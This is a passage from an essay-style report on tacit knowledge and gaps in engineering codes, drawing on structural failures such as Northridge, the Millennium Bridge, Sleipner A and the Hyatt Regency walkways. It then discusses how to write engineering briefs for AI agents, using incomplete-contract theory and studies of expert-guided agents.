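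The categories are disputed. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, points out that relational knowledge, which includes secrets, is tacit only in particular circumstances and relationships. Turner's *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that the collective kind is unnecessary, since an account of how people understand and interpret one another can explain the same things. This dispute matters less to someone writing a code, because on either view a newcomer learns by dealing with other people.

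Collins's best-known evidence comes from the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. American laboratories had already built one, and written instructions were available. Yet Thornton quotes Collins's finding that no scientist succeeded using written sources alone. Everyone who copied the laser had learned something crucial from personal contact. Even a scientist who already had a working laser found it surprisingly difficult to build a second.

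One of the missing details was the length of an electrical lead at the top of the device. The lead had to be short because of its inductance, its tendency to resist changes in current. In the early days scientists did not necessarily know this, but those who copied a working laser made the lead short anyway and so succeeded. Thornton doubts that this counts as tacit knowledge, since nobody seems to have known anything about the lead. Once someone had found the reason, the instruction "keep the top lead short" would have been enough. So the study is good evidence that written instructions left out things that mattered, but much weaker evidence that those things could not have been written down.

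### Judgment in the nuclear weapons laboratories

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi looked for tacit knowledge in a larger engineering organization by interviewing nearly 50 current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories about how designers work, avoiding classified matters. Their study is reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The physics was well established, the computers were among the fastest in the world, and the design programs had between 100,000 and a million lines of code, so the work might seem to need little judgment.

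The designers nevertheless said they needed judgment to decide which parts of a program's output to trust. One designer explained that several models might fit the same test data, and that each could be "completely wrong for some other set of circumstances" that nobody could specify in advance. The interviewees estimated that a new designer with a background in the relevant physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. New designers learned mostly by working with senior ones, who also reviewed their results. One designer had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed because, he said, it was "too dynamic".

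The manufacturing documentation had also never been exact enough to guarantee identical copies, and workers in the production plants learned to make up for what it left out. One source said that specifying everything about the products and processes would be "an infinite task". Most of that detail would make no difference to whether the product worked, but the plants could not always tell which details would. They sent reports of nicked and scratched parts to the laboratories, where designers decided whether the damage mattered.

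MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest treating such testimony with some caution. A permanent ban on nuclear testing was a real possibility at the time, and many designers were worried about it, so they had an interest in saying that their judgment depended on tests and that no document could replace it. The study also draws on historical evidence, which is less open to this suspicion. The Soviet and British weapons programs both began by trying to reproduce an American design, but the work turned out to be more like reinventing it than copying it. MacKenzie and Spinardi consider their evidence strong but not conclusive. Like the laser study, it shows how hard it was for people to work from documents alone, but not how much better the documents could have been.

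### The claim that know-how is knowledge of facts

In *Knowing how* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged Ryle's distinction by arguing that all know-how is knowledge of facts. On their account, knowing how to swim means knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for you to swim. If they are right, it may seem that a long enough book could contain all know-how. They reply to the regress argument that people can use a fact without deliberately considering it first. The philosopher Carl Ginet had earlier given the example of someone who leaves a room by turning the doorknob without a thought. She uses her knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, and needs no further rule for using it.

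The obvious objection is that someone can know the fact and lack the skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a beginner whose instructor points to a swimmer and correctly tells her, "That is a way in which you could swim too." She believes this but would still drown if thrown into the pool. Philosophers who side with Stanley and Williamson often answer that she doesn't know the fact in the right way. She knows it as an observer and lacks the swimmer's "practical mode of presentation", a way of thinking of the movements that is tied to carrying them out.

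Critics find the idea of a practical way of thinking obscure, or suspect that it brings know-how back in under another name. Carlotta Pavese tried to clarify it by comparing such a way of thinking to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps the system can already execute. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, saw no reason to take Stanley and Williamson's proposal seriously. According to Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, their account is highly contested and has led to several alternatives on both sides.

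Even if skill consists in knowing facts, an engineering code could still be incomplete, because reading a sentence does not give someone the practical grasp of a fact that defenders of this view say a skilled person has. On Pavese's version, the instructions break down into basic steps that the reader can already perform, and the text can't supply that ability. A code may also lack a fact that is easy to state because nobody has stated it, or even discovered it.

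A finite set of rules can cover infinitely many situations. "Add 2" applies to infinitely many numbers, and one stress limit can cover every beam that will ever be made from a certain grade of steel. The infinite number of situations engineers face therefore does not by itself explain why part of their practice stays unwritten. Where a code does fall short, the reasons are more specific, and they call for different remedies.

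### Five kinds of omission

| Omission | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten convention | Something practitioners know and could write down but have not | Many steel designers avoid using two grades of bolt with the same diameter on one job, because the crew might mix them up |
| Scope condition | An assumption under which a rule holds and which the rule does not state | A company's table of pipe sizes works for water but not for thick oil, and nothing on the table mentions water |
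| Open term | A word in a rule that readers must interpret for each case | A shut-off valve must be "readily accessible" |
| Unranked conflict | Two requirements that pull apart, with no written order of priority | A hot pipe leading into a pump should be short and straight to limit pressure loss, but bends let it expand without straining the pump |
| Unforeseen hazard | A danger that neither the rule's authors nor ordinary practitioners expected | In the 1930s, engineers adopted chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants, decades before chemists realized that they damage the ozone layer |

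An unwritten convention is easy to record once someone notices it. A company could add the advice about bolts to its design manual in one sentence. This is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, and it is hard to notice because people rarely think to mention what everyone around them knows. Newcomers can help by asking, as the intern in Oregon did when he needed the weight of a roof, but a company has no way of knowing how many conventions it has missed.

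Writing down more of a rule's scope conditions is a partial fix. The company can label its table of pipe sizes "for water" and add that the pipe must be clean and the water free of air. Each addition helps, but the writer can list only the conditions that come to mind, and the weapons designers could not name the circumstances in which a model would fail. Recording how someone derived the rule often helps more, as with the itemized weights behind the Oregon firm's roof figure.

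Defining an open term in more detail often replaces one gap with another. A committee could define "readily accessible" as "reachable quickly, without tools or a ladder". That rules out the valve above the ceiling but leaves "quickly" to be interpreted, just as "throughout its length" in the timber standard had to be interpreted for rafters. The committee could instead require that an operator be able to reach the valve within 10 seconds, which is much easier to check. But the rule would then reject a valve that takes 11 seconds to reach in a system where a minute's delay is harmless, and accept one that takes 9 seconds where the danger begins after 5. The number depends on an unstated assumption about how fast harm occurs, so the committee has replaced an open term with a scope condition. This can be worthwhile, since everyone will apply the rule in the same way. If the term stays open,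 someone eventually has to judge whether a particular valve counts as readily accessible, and the arguments of Polanyi, Ryle and Wittgenstein apply most directly to that judgment.

Engineers can resolve a conflict between two requirements by writing down which comes first. But 50 requirements form 1,225 pairs, and it is hard to tell in advance which will conflict, though most never will. A fixed order can also give bad results. If avoiding strain on the pump always came before limiting pressure loss, the designer would have to keep adding bends for ever smaller reductions in strain. A company can instead set a maximum for each, but it still has to choose the numbers, and a good choice for one plant may be poor for another. Experienced engineers may know how to balance the two, but sometimes the client has not decided which matters more, and somebody has to ask.

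The same flaw can belong to different categories at different companies. If a company's piping engineers all know to leave room for a fitter but have never written it down, the blocked valve in the pump layout results from an unwritten convention. If their manual already calls for "sufficient" room, the flaw results from an open term, and repeating the requirement in the brief won't help.

An unforeseen hazard isn't tacit knowledge, because nobody knew about it. Engineers had good reasons to choose chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither flammable nor very toxic, and a more experienced colleague could not have warned them about the ozone layer. Once scientists understood the damage, governments could write the danger into ordinary rules. Before such a discovery, engineers can only take general precautions such as testing, monitoring and leaving a safety margin. A failure caused by an unforeseen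 hazard shows that the code was incomplete, but it isn't evidence that engineers relying on their own judgment would have done better.

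## Design failures and what the written rules missed

The field studies did not show whether the engineers had judged correctly. After a failure, investigators can often establish what the rules required, whether the design met them and who had doubts beforehand. The steel frames that cracked in the 1994 Northridge earthquake followed a rule that turned out to be wrong. London's Millennium Bridge faced a danger that its design codes did not cover. The engineers of the Sleipner A offshore platform checked its concrete against a stress that their computer analysis had underestimated. The walkways of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City would not have collapsed if the designers had followed the written rules.

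### Northridge and the connection in the code

A steel moment frame resists wind and earthquakes through stiff joints between its beams and columns, without solid walls or diagonal braces. In the joint that became standard in California, workers welded the beam's flanges, the flat plates along its top and bottom, directly to the column. They bolted the web, the upright plate between the flanges, to a steel tab on the column.

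Engineers expected the beams of a steel moment frame to yield near the joints in a severe earthquake, bending permanently without breaking and so absorbing the energy of the shaking. Building codes therefore let them design the frame for a fraction of the force it would have to resist to stay undamaged. *Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings in Earthquakes*, a 2000 review by Reis and Bonowitz, reports that engineers believed the standard joint could undergo 0.015 to 0.02 radians of permanent rotation, about one degree, without losing much strength. If the joint broke first, the reduced design force was not justified.

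California engineers had settled on this joint by the mid-1970s, and the 1988 Uniform Building Code added it to the rules. Under the code, a joint with fully welded flanges and a strong enough web connection "may be considered to be adequate" to develop the beam's bending strength. An engineer who preferred another joint had to design it for 125 percent of that strength, so if the beam could resist 1,000 foot-kips, the joint had to resist 1,250. This made the standard joint easier to use, even for engineers who, according to the structural engineer Hamburger in *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames*, already saw problems with it.

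After the Northridge earthquake of January 17, 1994, an engineer opened a ceiling at the Santa Clarita city hall and a broken bolt fell on his head. Above him he found a crack at the weld between a beam's bottom flange and a column. Inspectors eventually found damage in roughly 100 buildings, many of which had looked sound from outside. Some joints had cracked before the steel around them yielded. No welded moment frame collapsed and the fractures killed nobody, so the code had met its basic aim. But repairs typically cost $5,000 to $8,000 per joint, and at least one owner found it more practical to demolish the building. Mahin, Malley and colleagues write in *Overview of a Program for Reduction of Earthquake Hazards* that most of the damaged buildings probably followed the codes and normal practice of the time, although poor workmanship seems to have played a major part in some.

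The main omission was a statement of the conditions the rule applied to. Before the earthquake, no research program had tested the joint with a beam deeper than 24 inches or heavier than 76 pounds per foot. Many of the fractures occurred in beams 30 or 36 inches deep that weighed up to 300 pounds per foot, and the code allowed the same joint for both. Together, cost-saving changes by designers and erectors had taken the joint well outside the tested conditions. Designers had moved to bigger beams because labor was expensive and a few large joints cost less than many small ones. Erectors had adopted a faster welding process, usually with a wire whose specification didn't require toughness, the ability to resist cracking.

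Even the smaller joints had often broken in the laboratory:

| Tests published | Beam depth | Result | Researchers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972–73 | Up to 24 inches | Four of five joints with bolted webs fractured abruptly | Excellent ductility overall |
| 1985 | 18 inches | Six of eight joints failed in a brittle way | The tests confirmed that the joint was adequate |
| 1987–88 | 18 and 21 inches | Only four of eight typical joints exceeded 0.01 radians | Weld fractures are dangerous, and good fabrication matters |
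| 1993 | 21 and 24 inches | Only one of eight joints exceeded 0.015 radians | Design practice needs a careful review |

Researchers blamed many of the fractures on poor welding, which they thought better inspection could prevent. Reis and Bonowitz acknowledge that the pattern may not have been apparent from any single study. The 1993 paper appeared a month before the earthquake. The same researchers had raised the concern earlier, but a welding expert objected that the flawed welds in their specimens were not typical of the industry. Inspections after the earthquake showed that such flaws were common. Egor Popov, the leading California researcher on these joints, later regretted that he had not been "sufficiently loudmouthed" about how bad they were.

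Practicing engineers were less worried than the test results warranted. SAC Joint Venture's *Lessons from Inspection, Evaluation, Repair and Construction of Welded Steel Moment Frames* summarizes interviews with engineers, inspectors, contractors and building officials after the earthquake. None of the engineers had expected the joints to fail in a brittle way. A few admitted they had been somewhat skeptical, but felt they had no basis for rejecting the code's premise that the joints would yield. All of them thought they knew too little about metallurgy and welding. The summary does not give the number of people interviewed, and engineers whose buildings have just cracked have good reason to say that nobody expected it. But the engineers also admitted that they had been too optimistic about the tests and had tended to forget the poor results, which is easier to believe because it reflects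 badly on them.

Ordinary competent judgment would probably not have caught the fault, because engineers had chosen the joint themselves more than a decade before the code adopted it. The code then made their mistaken judgment a rule. A specialist who gathered all the test reports would have had a better chance of catching the fault. An AI agent working from the 1988 code would have specified the standard joint, and an experienced reviewer would very likely have approved it.

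Software contributed to the problem. In the 1980s engineers began using personal computers to refine a frame within hours so that it used as little steel as the limits on stress and movement allowed. Reis and Bonowitz describe the result as a design "optimized for code compliance, but not necessarily for performance". The programs did not analyze the connections, which engineers assumed would work because the code prescribed them.

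### The Millennium Bridge and the walking crowd

The Millennium Bridge is a shallow suspension footbridge across the Thames. Up to 100,000 people crossed it on its opening day, June 10, 2000, with as many as 2,000 on it at once. When large groups crossed, the deck swayed sideways so much that some people had trouble walking and held on to the railings. The bridge closed two days later. Its vertical movement had stayed within the limits the designers predicted.

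In Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, two engineers from Arup, the engineering firm that designed the bridge, explain how the sway builds up. People push slightly sideways as they walk, and in a crowd these pushes mostly cancel out. Occasionally enough steps coincide by chance to move the deck a little. People then find it more comfortable to walk in time with the movement, so their pushes reinforce it, and the larger movement leads more of the crowd to do the same. Engineers call this synchronous lateral excitation.

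Arup measured the effect by having crowds walk across the closed bridge, starting with 100 people in July 2000. The average sideways force from each person, F, turned out to be proportional to the sideways velocity of the deck, V:

F = K × V

K is a constant. The bridge's damping resists its motion with a force c × V, so with N people walking, the net resistance is (c − N × K) × V. As long as N is smaller than c/K, any sway dies away. If a few extra people bring N above c/K, the crowd puts in more energy than the damping removes, and a previously steady bridge sways more and more until people can no longer walk normally.

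A footbridge could carry light traffic for decades without reaching its critical number of pedestrians, so its engineers would have no reason to doubt the design. The Arup engineers warn that a good record under smaller crowds does not show how a bridge will behave under larger ones.

The effect did not depend on the bridge's unusual form. *The London Millennium Footbridge* (Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2001) concludes that any bridge could move this way if it carried enough walkers and its natural rate of sideways vibration was below about 1.3 cycles per second. Some had already done so. A German report from 1972 described a new steel footbridge that shook strongly from side to side with 300 to 400 people on it at its opening ceremony. In 1975 someone filmed the Auckland Harbour Bridge, a large, conventional road bridge, swaying as a crowd of demonstrators crossed. But the design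 codes contained no check for the effect, and according to the Arup engineers, none of the published descriptions gave a figure for the force.

Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) called the phenomenon "previously unrecognised", but the earlier reports show that this was an overstatement. Code writers and ordinary bridge designers had not foreseen the hazard, but some people who studied vibration had. Most of the evidence about what designers knew comes from Arup, which had a reputation to protect. The Auckland film supports Arup's claim that the innovative design was not to blame, but it also shows that evidence of the phenomenon had been available for 25 years.

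A competent designer at the time would probably have missed the danger. One who searched the specialist literature might have found it and could then have arranged a crowd test or left room for dampers. Even then, the designer could not have calculated how many people the bridge would tolerate. An AI model might have an advantage if its training data included an obscure report that few bridge designers had read, but it would also have to recognize that the report mattered for this bridge.

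One of the two remedies Arup considered was to stiffen the bridge until its natural frequencies were too high for walkers to excite. The center span swayed at 0.49 cycles per second, so its frequency would have had to almost triple. Because frequency increases with the square root of stiffness, this meant making the span about nine times as stiff, and stiffer still to offset the weight of the added steel.

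The engineers instead chose to install 37 dampers that resist motion by forcing fluid through narrow openings. They wanted to raise the center span's damping from the bridge's original level of about 1 percent to more than 20 percent of critical damping, the level at which a displaced structure returns to rest without swinging. Their own tests had found no vertical effect of this kind, but other researchers believed it could happen, so the engineers also added devices against vertical vibration.

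### Sleipner A and the underestimated stress

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the Norwegian part of the North Sea. Its concrete base consisted of 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upward as shafts to support the deck. On August 23, 1991, workers were lowering the base in a fjord near Stavanger by letting water into it, to prepare for fitting the deck. A cell wall cracked and water poured in faster than the pumps could remove it. The base sank and broke up on the bottom. Nobody died, but the total loss was about $700 million.

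The Norwegian research organization SINTEF found two faults in the design. The steel reinforcement in a critical part of the wall had too little anchorage, and the computer analysis had underestimated the shear stress there by 47 percent. Shear is the tendency of one part of a wall to slide past the next. The engineers had used finite element analysis, in which a program divides a structure into small pieces and calculates how each one deforms. The pieces around the small triangular spaces between the round cells were too crude to represent the stress correctly.

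A shear check compares the calculated stress with the strength of the wall. Suppose the real stress is 100 units and the wall can withstand 80. An analysis that underestimates the stress by 47 percent gives 53, so the wall passes. The rule is sound and the comparison is correct, but an overstressed wall has passed because the calculated stress was wrong. The rule omits a scope condition, which is that the analysis must be accurate enough at the place the engineer is checking. A code can state this in general terms, but it can't list every way of dividing up a structure badly for analysis.

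A competent engineer could have caught this error with the knowledge of the time. When water presses evenly on a strip of wall between two similar supports, each support carries half the total force, however the program divides up the wall. Seawater at a depth of 65 meters presses with about 65 metric tons on every square meter, and an engineer can multiply that pressure by half the width of the wall to get a rough shear force within minutes. A more careful computer analysis after the accident predicted that the wall would fail at a depth of 62 meters, and it had failed at 65.

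The builder had already completed a series of similar platforms, so inexperience does not obviously explain the failure. The structural engineers Gainsburg studied distrusted computer results and checked them against other evidence, but a team under time pressure can easily neglect this habit, especially when the output resembles that of earlier successful jobs. A company could turn the habit into a written rule requiring an independent hand calculation for every critical wall, but someone would still have to decide which walls were critical.

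### The Hyatt Regency and the rule nobody followed

Three walkways crossed the lobby of the Hyatt Regency in Kansas City, hanging from the roof on steel rods. The second-floor walkway hung directly beneath the fourth-floor one. On the evening of July 17, 1981, about a year after the hotel opened, these two walkways fell into the crowded lobby. *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), published by the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), gives the number of dead as 113, while a later court ruling gives 114.

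The original drawings showed long rods running from the roof through the beams of the fourth-floor walkway and on to the second-floor walkway, with each walkway resting on its own nuts. The steel fabricator found this awkward to make and proposed two sets of shorter rods, one to hold the fourth-floor walkway and another to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth. The connections under the fourth-floor beams then had to support both walkways. It was as if two people were hanging from a rope and the lower one let go and grabbed the other's ankles. The rope carries the same weight, but the upper person's grip has to hold twice as much.

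The investigators estimated from a videotape that 63 people were on the two walkways when they fell. The most heavily loaded connection was carrying only 31 percent of the load that a connection designed to the Kansas City Building Code should withstand. With the original rods, the connections would have had about 60 percent of the strength the code required. The steel was the same either way, but the change to the rods doubled the load on the connection and so roughly halved the percentage. The original design also violated the code, although the investigators concluded that it would have held the crowd that evening. Neither the materials nor the workmanship played a significant part.

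The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988) explains how the connection escaped scrutiny. By custom, a structural engineer could leave a connection's design to the fabricator and indicate this in how they drew it. The project engineer testified that he had meant the fabricator to design this one, but the fabricator took the drawing to show a finished design. The unwritten convention therefore contributed to the confusion, but the structural engineer was still responsible for every connection.

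The steel industry's manual contained ready-made designs for simple connections, which a fabricator could look up without an engineer. But this connection needed its own calculation, because it carried a concentrated load and the failure of one such connection could bring down the whole walkway. The code set the required strength, and an engineer had to work out whether the connection met it.

People raised the matter several times. A technician at the engineering firm asked about the strength of the rods and the change from one set to two. The project engineer replied that the new arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". An architect testified that he, too, had been assured it was safe. The engineer said he had made a shear calculation for the change, but the firm's records contained none. The lobby roof later collapsed during construction, and the owner paid the firm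 extra to check the design of the entire lobby. The firm reported that the walkways were satisfactory, though it had checked only the roof steel. The state board revoked the licenses of the project engineer and of the engineer who had sealed the drawings, and the court upheld the revocations.

Here the engineer's judgment was wrong and the written rule was right. A short calculation would have shown that the two arrangements were not "basically the same", and checking either one against the code would have shown that the connection was too weak. The officials and engineers in Washington State who refused to accept 30 years of experience in place of reasons were guarding against this sort of answer. An AI agent that checked every connection after every change, instead of accepting a senior colleague's assurance, would have improved on what happened in Kansas City, but only if its model included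 the connection and traced the load through both sets of rods.

### How codes change after a failure

After the Northridge earthquake, the organization that published the Uniform Building Code took less than eight months to remove the faulty connection from the code. An emergency change in September 1994 required engineers to test their designs by bending a joint back and forth, to show that it could deform enough without breaking. At first engineers had no agreed standard for passing, and few projects could wait for a series of tests, so many developers switched to other kinds of structure. As results accumulated, engineers could rely on other people's tests, but many of the early tests had used very large beams, so new buildings that relied on those tests had to use very large beams too.

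Reis and Bonowitz point out that the new rules also repeated an old mistake, because officials came to require only two or three matching tests. So few tests provide little evidence of reliability. If one in five joints of a certain type were defective, three tests in a row would still pass about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

A lasting replacement took much longer. A $12 million federally funded research program produced guidelines in 2000, with design criteria for eight tested connections, but building codes could not adopt them because they were not a national standard. According to *AISC 358* (Hamburger, 2014), the American Institute of Steel Construction set up a committee in 2001 and published a suitable standard in 2005, eleven years after the earthquake. The standard covered three types of connection at first and eight by 2014. It also specifies which column shapes engineers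 may use with the connections. The 1988 provision had no such limits to keep its use within what the evidence supported.

A committee can also draw the wrong lesson from a failure. Some of the first cracks found were in a building that relied on only a few moment-resisting joints. Partly because of such early findings, code writers introduced a factor that encourages designers to spread the load over more joints. Later analysis of the damage data found no useful correlation between cracking and the number of joints sharing the load. The factor may still be sensible for other reasons, since a building with more joints can better withstand the loss of one.

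Revisions often stay close to the details of the last accident. Cohen (2018), in *Recurring Structural Failures*, a forensic engineer's critique of how the profession learns, gives the example of a 22-story apartment building in East London, where a gas explosion on the 18th floor caused a partial collapse in 1968. Two years later Britain and New York City adopted rules to stop such local damage from spreading. According to Cohen, the rules repeatedly referred to walls and wall panels, probably because the London building had been assembled from concrete panels. They did not explicitly require engineers to consider the structure as a three-dimensional whole.

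The Millennium Bridge shows how a hazard that once took rare specialist knowledge to recognize can become a routine calculation. Its designers called for standard procedures to include a check for sideways movement. *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, by two other Arup engineers, Low and Burnton, sets out how to design a footbridge with the effect in mind, and Arup's *The Millennium Bridge* states that the firm's innovations on the project still shape codes and standards. A designer who uses such a check no longer needs to know about the Auckland case, but somebody still has to choose how dense a crowd to design for. Arup designed its repair for two people per square meter, compared with a peak of about 1.3 to 1.5 on opening day, and warned that future projects would need to discuss this choice carefully because high damping is expensive.

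### Why failures give a one-sided picture

These four cases can't show how often codes leave out something important, because people investigate structures that fall down or shake and rarely those that work. Codes have also prevented many failures, though the number is unknown because no agency writes a report when a required calculation reveals a weak connection and someone corrects the drawing before construction. A list of disasters therefore makes written rules look less useful than they are.

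Even the failures can be hard to count. Most early inspections after the Northridge earthquake counted welding flaws from the original construction as earthquake damage, and these flaws made up more than half of the "damage" found in 1994. Some publications later claimed that 200 steel frames had been damaged, about twice the figure that Reis and Bonowitz consider correct. Nearly half of the inspected buildings had no damage to their connections.

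Investigators also find some causes more easily than others. Cohen observes that forensic engineers often compare a failed structure with the same codes its designers used. Lawsuits seldom require anyone to ask why the designers chose that kind of structure. Published accounts may therefore give too much weight to errors in calculation and too little to poor choices made early in the design, where codes help least. Hindsight has the opposite effect, because once everyone knows which joint broke, an ambiguous test result from 1985 looks like a clear warning.

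The failures also do not show that engineers would do better with fewer rules. *Engineering Judgment and the Design That Got Away*, a paper on how contractors' cost pressure weakened house designs in Florida, treats judgment as a fragile basis for design and questions how far it should replace numerical analysis or experiments.

Commercial pressure also affects rules. In 1994 building officials in Los Angeles drafted a law requiring owners to have their steel frames inspected. To make it politically acceptable, they reduced the area it covered, which cut the number of buildings from about 1,000 to 300, and then exempted residential buildings under pressure from owners. The steel industry had also paid for much of the research behind the code's welded joint, as makers of other building materials did for their own products.

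A lack of failures can mislead engineers too. Before Northridge, they considered welded steel frames proven, partly because they knew of so little damage. But investigators had closely inspected fewer than a dozen of these buildings after the major earthquakes in Alaska (1964), San Fernando (1971) and Mexico City (1985). The 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake had cracked some frames in the San Francisco area, but in most of those buildings nobody looked for the cracks until after Northridge.

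## Writing an engineering task for an AI agent

An engineer who wants an AI agent to design part of a small canopy might write this brief:

> Design a timber beam for the canopy over the clinic's side entrance. It spans 16 feet and supports a strip of roof 5 feet wide. Use our standard roof weight. Follow the 2021 International Building Code and the standards it refers to. Keep the beam as light and shallow as possible.

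A beam designed by an agent could pass every written check and still be wrong in several ways. The firm might always allow for a sign that somebody will later hang from the canopy, but never have written this convention down. The firm's standard roof weight of 15 pounds per square foot assumes asphalt shingles, an unstated scope condition, but the architect has drawn clay tiles. As with the hip beam in Oregon, the open term "throughout its length" in the timber standard leaves it unclear whether rafters every 24 inches give the beam's top edge enough support. There may also be a hazard that the brief could not mention because nobody has foreseen it.

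The last sentence of the brief sets two conflicting goals, a light beam and a shallow one, without ranking them. The bending strength of a rectangular beam depends on its width times the square of its depth. A beam that is 20 percent shallower must therefore be 56 percent wider to be equally strong (1 / 0.8² = 1.56), which makes it 25 percent heavier (1.56 × 0.8 = 1.25). The agent has to decide for itself how much extra weight to accept for a shallower beam.

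The brief also leaves out plain facts, such as the length of the clinic's main roof. The ASCE 7 method needs that length to calculate the load from snow that may drift off the main roof onto the canopy. An agent that starts this calculation will notice the missing length, but one that never considers drift will get no warning, because the beam calculation runs without a drift load. Suppose the roof and ordinary snow together weigh 40 pounds per square foot and the drift adds another 40. The load on each foot of beam, w, rises from 200 to 400 pounds, and the bending moment at midspan, wL²/8, doubles from 6,400 to 12,800 foot-pounds.

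A colleague in the same office would probably manage with these five sentences. She has seen the drawings, so she knows about the tiles and the main roof, and she remembers the sign from the last canopy. She can ask the architect how much the depth matters. She has reason to worry about what the brief omits, because a bad design could get the firm sued and the engineer in charge could lose their license. The engineer who wrote the brief relies on all this, usually without thinking about it. Relying on it sometimes goes wrong between people too, as with the walkway connection in Kansas City.

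### The incomplete-contract account

Economists and lawyers have long studied instructions that leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. A complete contract would set the reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write one, because people can't think of every situation, drafting takes time, and a court can't enforce a term if it can't verify the facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a court fill it once they know more. A seemingly complete order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop or peas that arrive rotten.

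Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the rewards developers write for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons. In their example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because it is rewarded only for moving boxes. A person paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either. Courts and social norms add implied terms to her contract. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they agree to the job, so they can safely leave much unwritten. In engineering contracts, the standard of care supplies many of the implied terms.

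An AI agent would need another source for the implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will draw on norms from outside the reward for the particular task. They consider writing a community's norms into the system as impossible as writing a complete contract. For example, if the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, the mover should perhaps let the vase break, unless the patients believe the vase is sacred. They would instead build systems that predict how a community would judge an action in its context and count predicted condemnation against it. In the canopy job, the agent would have to predict that an experienced reviewer would object to a beam with no allowance for a sign, and treat that objection as a fault in the design.

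An agent built on a language model starts from a better position than the box-carrying robot, because it can read a brief in ordinary English and its training text contained a great deal about both vases and beams. Experiments are needed to find out how many of the implied terms it can supply, since the 2018 paper makes an argument but doesn't test it. Engineering norms are also harder to predict than the norm against breaking vases, which nearly everyone knows. Perhaps only a dozen people know about the sign. A court can wait for expert witnesses to explain the norms after something has gone wrong, but the agent needs them beforehand. Even an agent that correctly predicts what the profession would accept can produce a bad design, since the profession had accepted the welded joints that cracked at Northridge.

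The analogy is weakest on penalties. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that external penalties seem hard to carry over to AI. An agent can't lose a license or pay damages, so the liability stays with the engineer who seals the drawing. This gives the engineer a strong reason to write a careful brief and check the result, but any care the agent takes has to come from its training and instructions.

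They also cite the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that strong rewards for a measurable task can draw effort away from one that is hard to measure. Teachers paid according to test scores, for example, may spend less time on creative problem-solving. In the canopy brief, readiness for future changes is much harder to measure than weight. By asking for the lightest beam, the engineer invites the agent to remove any spare strength that would have carried the sign.

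### Longer rules, reasons and worked examples

Adding rules can fix omissions that the writer has noticed, including open terms that a number can replace. For example, "Allow for a 200-pound sign" supplies the missing convention in one line, and a maximum depth settles the conflict between light and shallow. But more rules don't help with conventions that nobody thinks to mention, and each new rule can conflict with the old ones.

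Reasons help most with scope conditions, as with the Oregon firm's itemized roof weight. They can also clarify an open term, because a support's purpose helps show how much support is enough. They can even settle a conflict. If the architect wants a shallow beam only so that it lines up with the window frames, there is no benefit in making it shallower than that. Developers can also train models on reasons, which is different from putting them in a brief.

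*Mise en Place for Agentic Coding* (Zigler, 2026) describes giving AI agents written reasons for a product's design during a five-hour software contest. Most of the dozen or so teams started programming within 15 minutes. Zigler first spent about two hours preparing ten documents, totaling 9,386 words, for a tool that helps students do research in a magazine's archive. The documents included dictated thoughts on how good teaching leaves students room to think. The specification explained why the product should work as it did, so that agents could settle small choices without asking. Four agents then built the tool in parallel. Bugs appeared, but the overall structure needed no rework. Zigler acknowledges that one project without a comparison can't show that the preparation was the reason, especially since Zigler had worked in both teaching and software.

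Worked examples can convey things that nobody has put into words. Drawings of three earlier canopies might show the agent how the firm usually supports a beam and how much depth it accepts to save weight. But the examples fit more than one rule, as they did for Wittgenstein's pupil. If all three canopies have beams 6 inches wide, the designers may have needed the width for strength, or the local lumberyard may have stocked nothing else. Old files also tend to contain only the final calculation. An example would probably teach more if it included a design the firm rejected and explained why.

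### Guidance taken from experts

A company can also interview its experts and build what they say into the agent. Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, did this at Siemens for an agent that plots the results of engineering simulations. They interviewed an expert on the simulation software and an expert on data visualization for 60 to 90 minutes each. The simulation expert gave explicit rules, which the team turned into software. One was to check whether an optimization has settled on a stable answer before analyzing its results. The visualization expert gave design guidelines, which the team put into the agent's instructions. These included using dashed lines for values that haven't settled and showing no more than two variables on certain plots.

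Twelve evaluators compared this agent with a language model that could look up manuals and sample programs but had none of the experts' rules. Across five tasks involving batteries, motors and a suspension part, the agent's plots averaged 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the language model's averaged 0.85. Every program from both systems ran. On two tasks, the language model put 14 quantities on one axis whose range was so large that the lines were useless. The gains were largest on plots of how values change during an optimization, where the visualization expert had supplied detailed rules. They were smallest on plots comparing variables, where some evaluators seem to have faulted the agent's choice of what to compare. The agent also couldn't detect outliers (designs that differ sharply from the rest), which a human expert had highlighted.

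Ulan uulu and colleagues describe this as codifying tacit knowledge, but the experts stated their rules directly in the interviews. In this report's terms, most of that knowledge was unwritten convention. The study is good evidence that a company can recover valuable conventions in a few hours, at least for charts. The evaluators judged the plots partly on clear visual presentation, which the guidelines also prescribed, so a large gain is not surprising.

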